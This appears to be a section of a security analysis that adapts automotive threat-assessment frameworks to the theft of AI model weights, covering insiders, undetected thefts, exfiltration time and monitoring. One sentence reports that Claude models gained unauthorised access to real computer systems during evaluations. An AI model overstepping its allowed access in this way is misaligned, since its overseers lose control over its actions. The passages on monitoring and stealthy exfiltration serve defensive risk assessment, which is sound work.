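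From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons also did not run on traffic from the same platforms. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges with the models. The outside companies, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and Anthropic found many of the checks inadequate. It wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these companies. A later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

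This was misuse of models, not theft, but it illustrates a missing branch. Anthropic's February 2026 report did not cover these platforms as a source of risk. After discovering the problem, the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". A branch missing under an OR node can be expected to cause this kind of underestimate.

These people are also hard to classify, because Anthropic would see them as a supplier's staff, while the supplier would see them as insiders. An attacker who took such a job would be using candidate placement, which RAND lists under human intelligence, against a vendor, which RAND lists under supply chains. In an attack tree, the heading doesn't matter as long as the path appears exactly once. But if different teams divide a list between them, the security staff and the purchasing department might each leave this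 path to the other.

AI agents that work inside a company now raise a similar problem, because they have legitimate access, as employees do, and could misuse it or follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations that ran without the models' usual safeguards against hacking.

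### Thefts that leave no record

A record of no thefts is weak evidence that there were none, because nobody knows how likely a theft is to become public. If each theft independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that five thefts would all remain unknown to the public would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be only 3%.

For states, the lower figure seems more plausible. RAND's interviewees knew of many attacks that the public did not, and Nevo and colleagues cite research that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Frontier language models have been worth stealing for only a few years. If a state stole one in mid-2026 and the victim took two years to notice, the theft would not become known until 2028.

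Known insiders are also a biased sample. An employee who steals clumsily is more likely to end up in court, so a developer that prepared only for somebody like Ding would be preparing for one of the easier opponents. Nobody can calculate a rate of insider theft from the case, because that would require knowing how many employees had similar access and how many of them took something unnoticed. The case does rule out a rating of "infeasible" for an employee who wants to remove confidential documents.

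Whether a company can find an incident afterwards depends on what records it kept. The setting that switched off Anthropic's filters for its contractors also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. Anthropic could still investigate because the raw transcripts existed, and it used another of its models to search every message that people had sent. If somebody copies a file and no system records it, investigators have no records of the copying to search.

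## Where the assumptions about vehicle fleets fail

Standards bodies designed the automotive ratings for carmakers, and some of the assumptions behind them don't hold for model weights. An AI developer can record every access to the few machines that store the weights, while a carmaker has far less control over the cars it has sold, which spend years in other people's possession.

### Many cars, few copies

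The published edition of ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to vehicles in series production and excludes prototypes. Under the current text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), authorities approve vehicles by type, so one analysis covers every car of that type. EVITA assumes that a car's electronics operate in an "uncontrolled environment" and notes that attackers may modify their own vehicles to attack others.

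Attackers cannot buy a copy of an AI developer's data centre to practise on, but they can practise on the commercial products inside it, because other customers use the same ones. Preparing an attack is therefore probably much harder when the target is something the developer built itself.

The score for the window of opportunity depends on the length of access and the number of targets an attack requires. A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, so the number of targets never raises the score.

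Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, propose making the number of affected vehicles part of the impact rating. They derived an example scale from UK vehicle statistics for June 2021:

| Impact | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|
| Severe | 1 million or more |
| Major | 300,000 to 1 million |
| Moderate | 25,000 to 300,000 |
| Negligible | Fewer than 25,000 |

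The UK had 6,104 Tesla Model X cars, the model in the copied-key attack, and this scale would rate the impact of an attack on all of them as negligible. It would give the same rating to the theft of an AI model that exists in five copies, although each copy contains everything the thief wants. The scale makes sense for cars because a flaw in a popular car can harm more people. Extra copies of the weights give a thief more places to try without making the theft more harmful.

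The automotive assumption does fit a model that runs on a customer's premises. A customer trying to extract the weights from its own machines would be in much the same position as the car owners Oberti and colleagues describe, who tamper with their own engines.

### Whose harm counts

Damage scenarios cover only harm to road users, whom ISO/SAE define broadly enough to include pedestrians and vehicle owners. The theft of model weights affects no road user, so on a literal reading there is no damage to rate. If the impact were rated negligible instead, the feasibility rating would not affect the result. Bühl points out in *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* that the standard's example matrix gives negligible impact the same risk value at all four levels of feasibility.

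Bühl, who manages a TARA product at itemis, discusses a closer case, the firmware of a vehicle's control unit. Someone who alters the firmware may hurt people, because the car then runs manipulated code, while someone who copies it takes the manufacturer's know-how without endangering anyone on the road. Bühl recommends rating the manufacturer's loss as well, and deciding once for the whole company whose harm counts. Otherwise two analysts can produce ratings that each look consistent but are not comparable.

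An AI developer that rated its own losses would have precedents in other automotive texts, which cover more than harm to road users. UNECE defines risk to include harm to "the organization", and its list of threats includes the extraction of proprietary software. EVITA lists the intellectual property of manufacturers and suppliers among the things to protect. Röttgermann and colleagues note that financial impact means the organisation's loss in HEAVENS, but the road user's loss in ISO/SAE 21434.

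Rating the financial loss from stolen weights would need a different scale. EVITA describes a loss of about €10 as low, €100 as moderate and €1,000 as heavy, and its highest level is for heavy losses across multiple vehicles. Training a frontier model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so every theft would get the highest rating, whether the model was nearly obsolete or the developer's best.

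Harm to the public is harder to rate for stolen weights than for an attack on a car. If an attacker makes a car brake suddenly, any collision follows within seconds. The harm from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them, perhaps months later. A criminal group that sells access to the model would cause very different harm from a state that uses it for research, and a single impact rating for "weights stolen" would hide that difference.

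Bühl considers impact the most subjective part of a TARA even for vehicles. People who disagree about feasibility can compare their scores for time, expertise and the other factors, but impact has no such breakdown. One of Bühl's tests would still be useful for weights. Before treating something as an asset, the analyst has to complete a sentence that names the property at risk, the consequence of losing it and who would suffer. For stolen weights, the property is confidentiality, and the analyst needs one sentence for the developer and another for the public.

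### Easy targets and chosen ones

EVITA treats attacks that take more effort as less likely, because fewer people could carry them out. This is reasonable for cars, which have many potential thieves. It fails if the few organisations capable of an attack are also the ones that want the asset most. If only five organisations could steal a certain model, and all five were trying to, their small number would not make theft unlikely.

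If one car is well protected, a thief can probably switch to another of similar value nearby, so a carmaker benefits from being a harder target than its competitors. A state that wants a particular AI model has no substitute for it. Nevo and colleagues write that top-priority state operations have dedicated teams that can tailor their research to each target organisation.

The same difference affects attempts to judge feasibility by profit. Oberti and colleagues estimate the market for a type of tampering by multiplying the number of potential customers by the most that a vehicle owner would pay. They then calculate how many sales would cover the cost of developing the attack. For example, if development cost €100,000 and each sale brought in €600 but cost €100 to carry out, a lone seller would need

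€100,000 ÷ (€600 − €100) = 200 sales.

A single buyer, or a state that wanted the model for itself, could justify the entire cost of stealing the weights, so weight theft doesn't depend on a market like this.

Attackers still look for the easiest path into a chosen developer, so it is still correct to rate an OR node by its most feasible branch. If several developers have comparable models, an attacker who would accept any of them can also pick the least secure developer. Being more secure than other developers therefore gives some protection, though much less to a developer whose model is clearly ahead.

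EVITA also contains a more cautious assumption that suits weight theft better, namely that somebody will attempt every possible attack that offers even a small benefit. Success then depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds what the system can withstand, not on the number of potential attackers.

### Repair after the first attack

In 2015, researchers took control of an unmodified car over the mobile phone network. A recall of 1.4 million vehicles for software updates followed, according to Fowler and Maple. UNECE expects manufacturers to have processes for mitigating such threats "within a reasonable timeframe". Mitigating a threat after its discovery works because most of the fleet is still unharmed at that point.

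Attacks on cars can also do permanent harm, including killing people, but repairing the other cars prevents more deaths. A carmaker can therefore correct a mistaken feasibility rating after the first incident and still save most of what it was protecting. An AI developer may not be able to, because the thief keeps the stolen model even after the developer repairs its systems. Those repairs protect only its next model and any others that have not been stolen.

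A quick response can still help while the weights are being copied, but ISO/SAE 21434 offers little guidance for this. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, compared the standard with established procedures for handling computer security incidents and found that it lets incident handling begin only as part of handling a known vulnerability. They object that a company may notice an attack before it knows which flaw the attacker used, and should then prioritize containing the attack. This matters even more for weights, because the developer has to stop the copying before working out how the intruder got in.

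The standard also defines an incident as a situation "in the field". Grimm and colleagues observe that this could exclude attacks during development. A carmaker may be able to tolerate this gap, but a frontier model can be at its most valuable before release. They base their criticism mainly on comparing documents, since the car industry had little experience of handling incidents, but the definition's wording is easy to check.

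### A design that keeps changing

The approval rules suit a product whose basic design lasts for years. Under UNECE's regulation, a manufacturer's certificate for its security management system is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must report its monitoring results at least once a year and notify the authority of any change to a vehicle type that affects its security performance. These duties continue until no vehicle of that type remains in use.

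An AI developer's software, staff, suppliers and computing clusters can change from week to week. Any of these changes might open a new attack path or make an existing one easier, so an annual review could be out of date well before the next one.

Carmakers already struggle to keep their risk assessments current. Grimm and colleagues drew on their own projects and discussions with practitioners at seven or more automotive companies. They point out that the regulation requires an up-to-date risk assessment, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies the TARA during the concept phase and is not explicit about how to update it, beyond a side note that threat scenarios can be updated.

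In the proposed continual process, each new weakness leads to one of two updates. If the weakness lies on a known attack path, the analyst revises the path's feasibility rating where necessary. If no known path includes it, the analyst has missed a threat and must add it. In an attack tree, these updates mean changing a leaf value or adding a branch. The procedure would work equally well for an AI developer, but the workload would be much heavier if the system changed every week.

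A carmaker may have to protect a vehicle type for decades, whereas a model's weights are probably worth much less to thieves once better models are freely available. The developer therefore has the advantage of protecting each model for a shorter time, although it has to update its assessment of weight theft more often.

### Accepting a low rating

No manufacturer can remove every risk, so ISO/SAE 21434 requires the final security argument to show that the remaining risks "are not unreasonable". itemis says analysts repeat the TARA until the remaining risk is acceptable. An attack path with very low feasibility gets a low risk value even if its impact is severe, so a manufacturer might well accept it.

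Accepting a small risk of theft is easier to justify for a large fleet. If thieves steal 0.01% of a million cars each year, the carmaker can predict the loss of 100 cars fairly well and improve the others. An AI developer with one leading model can't average its losses this way, because a single successful theft is enough to lose the model.

Repeated attempts make that single success more likely. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

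1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table shows how quickly this grows:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

Nevo and colleagues warn that many attempts raise the overall chance of success above the score for a single operation. The right-hand column corresponds to RAND's estimate of more than 100 OC4 operations a year for each leading state. But a state spreads those operations over all its targets, so the middle column may be more realistic for one developer. Even in that column, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 40% chance overall.

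To keep the chance of any success below about 10% over 100 attempts, a developer would have to keep each attempt's chance of success to about 0.1%. The developer couldn't confirm this with either scale, because RAND's lowest score covers everything up to 20% and a feasibility rating isn't a probability.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because they all face the same defences. Suppose the developer doesn't know how good its defences are. There is a 50% chance that they are strong and no attempt can succeed, and a 50% chance that they are weak and each attempt has a 2% chance. On average, an attempt has a 1% chance of success. But over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

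0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%,

compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. Shared defences therefore make the formula too pessimistic in this example.

Learning can change the result in either direction. Attackers may learn from each failure and improve their next attempt. EVITA also notes that an attack takes less effort to repeat once somebody has carried it out, so a success against another company could make the next attack easier. But a developer that notices a failed attempt can fix the weakness behind it. The table is therefore more useful as a warning about small probabilities than as a forecast.

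Perfect security is impossible, so a developer still has to accept some risk, and the automotive practice of writing down the reasons for accepting it would be useful. The reasons would have to include how many attempts the developer expects and over what period, because a very low feasibility rating would not be enough on its own.

### The time it takes to copy the weights

The secrets in a car, such as cryptographic keys, are often tiny, so copying them takes almost no time. Elapsed time in a vehicle TARA therefore consists mostly of finding a weakness and developing an attack. Model weights can fill terabytes, and copying them without being noticed may take much longer. Roughly,

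copying time = size of the weights ÷ transfer rate that escapes notice.

Doubling the size of the weights doubles the time needed to transfer them out, as does halving the transfer rate. This is one reason RAND suggests physical limits on the bandwidth between systems that hold weights and the outside world.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate that better monitoring could extend the time needed to copy a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. They add that a model may lose its value before such a slow theft is complete.

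The change from one day to 200 days would raise two of the five factors in attack potential. On the time scale from Pickford and colleagues, elapsed time would rise from 0 points to 10. The window of opportunity would rise from 1 point to 10, because EVITA classes an attack that needs more than a month of access as "difficult" even if it has only one target. The two increases total 19 points, more than enough to move a path from high feasibility to low. These figures cover only the copying, not a complete attack.

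Some of those points may count the same obstacle twice. EVITA acknowledges that the two factors are related, but explains that long access can also increase the risk of detection. Counting both is reasonable if somebody is watching, but an unwatched thief can copy faster, so the extra points no longer apply.

Like the smart-card rules, EVITA gives an infinite score to attacks that take too long to be useful, and grades them "not practical". This grade would suit slow copying better than slow preparation, because even a patient state can't start copying weights before they exist. Limiting the transfer rate therefore helps even against an attacker who prepared long in advance.

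The size of the weights offers less protection against a thief who doesn't mind being noticed. Such a thief only has to finish before the developer can intervene, and discovering the theft afterwards doesn't undo it. The formula also doesn't apply to the physical theft of storage hardware. The developer has to assess these cases separately, and should not give every attack path extra points because the file is large.

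### How small numbers help the defender

Having few copies is also an advantage, because a developer can gather them on a few monitored systems, as Nevo and colleagues recommend, while a carmaker can't gather up the cars it has sold. UNECE requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles after registration while respecting the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly over consent. An AI developer can monitor its own servers much more closely, and can change the protection of every copy without asking many separate owners to install an update.

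This advantage shrinks as the developer serves the model from more locations, some of which belong to other companies. It is greatest for an unreleased model that only a few employees use, which may also be the model a state most wants to steal.

The contrast with cars is also limited, because modern vehicles depend on central servers. The UN regulation's list of threats begins with these servers and includes insiders, intruders, data loss at cloud providers and accidental sharing of data. Many of these threats could also apply to an AI developer's servers, though the kind of data differs. The regulation also lists countermeasures for systems outside the vehicle.

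Attacks on such systems can affect many vehicles at once. Fowler and Maple collected 27 vehicle security incidents from a 25-year period. In one, from 2010, a former employee remotely disabled multiple vehicles or sounded their horns. In another, from 2019, compromised fleet-management apps gave access to thousands of accounts and could have immobilised thousands of vehicles. In cases like these, a carmaker can't assume that each attack will do only a small part of the total harm.

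The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) assesses connected vehicles and their supply chains across the EU. ISO/SAE 21434 instead takes the perspective of a single item, and it lets analysts consider external servers but leaves them outside its scope. The UN regulation's server threats are therefore a better starting point for weight theft than the standard's vehicle components, but an analyst would still need a feasibility scale that suits a few closely guarded copies of the weights.
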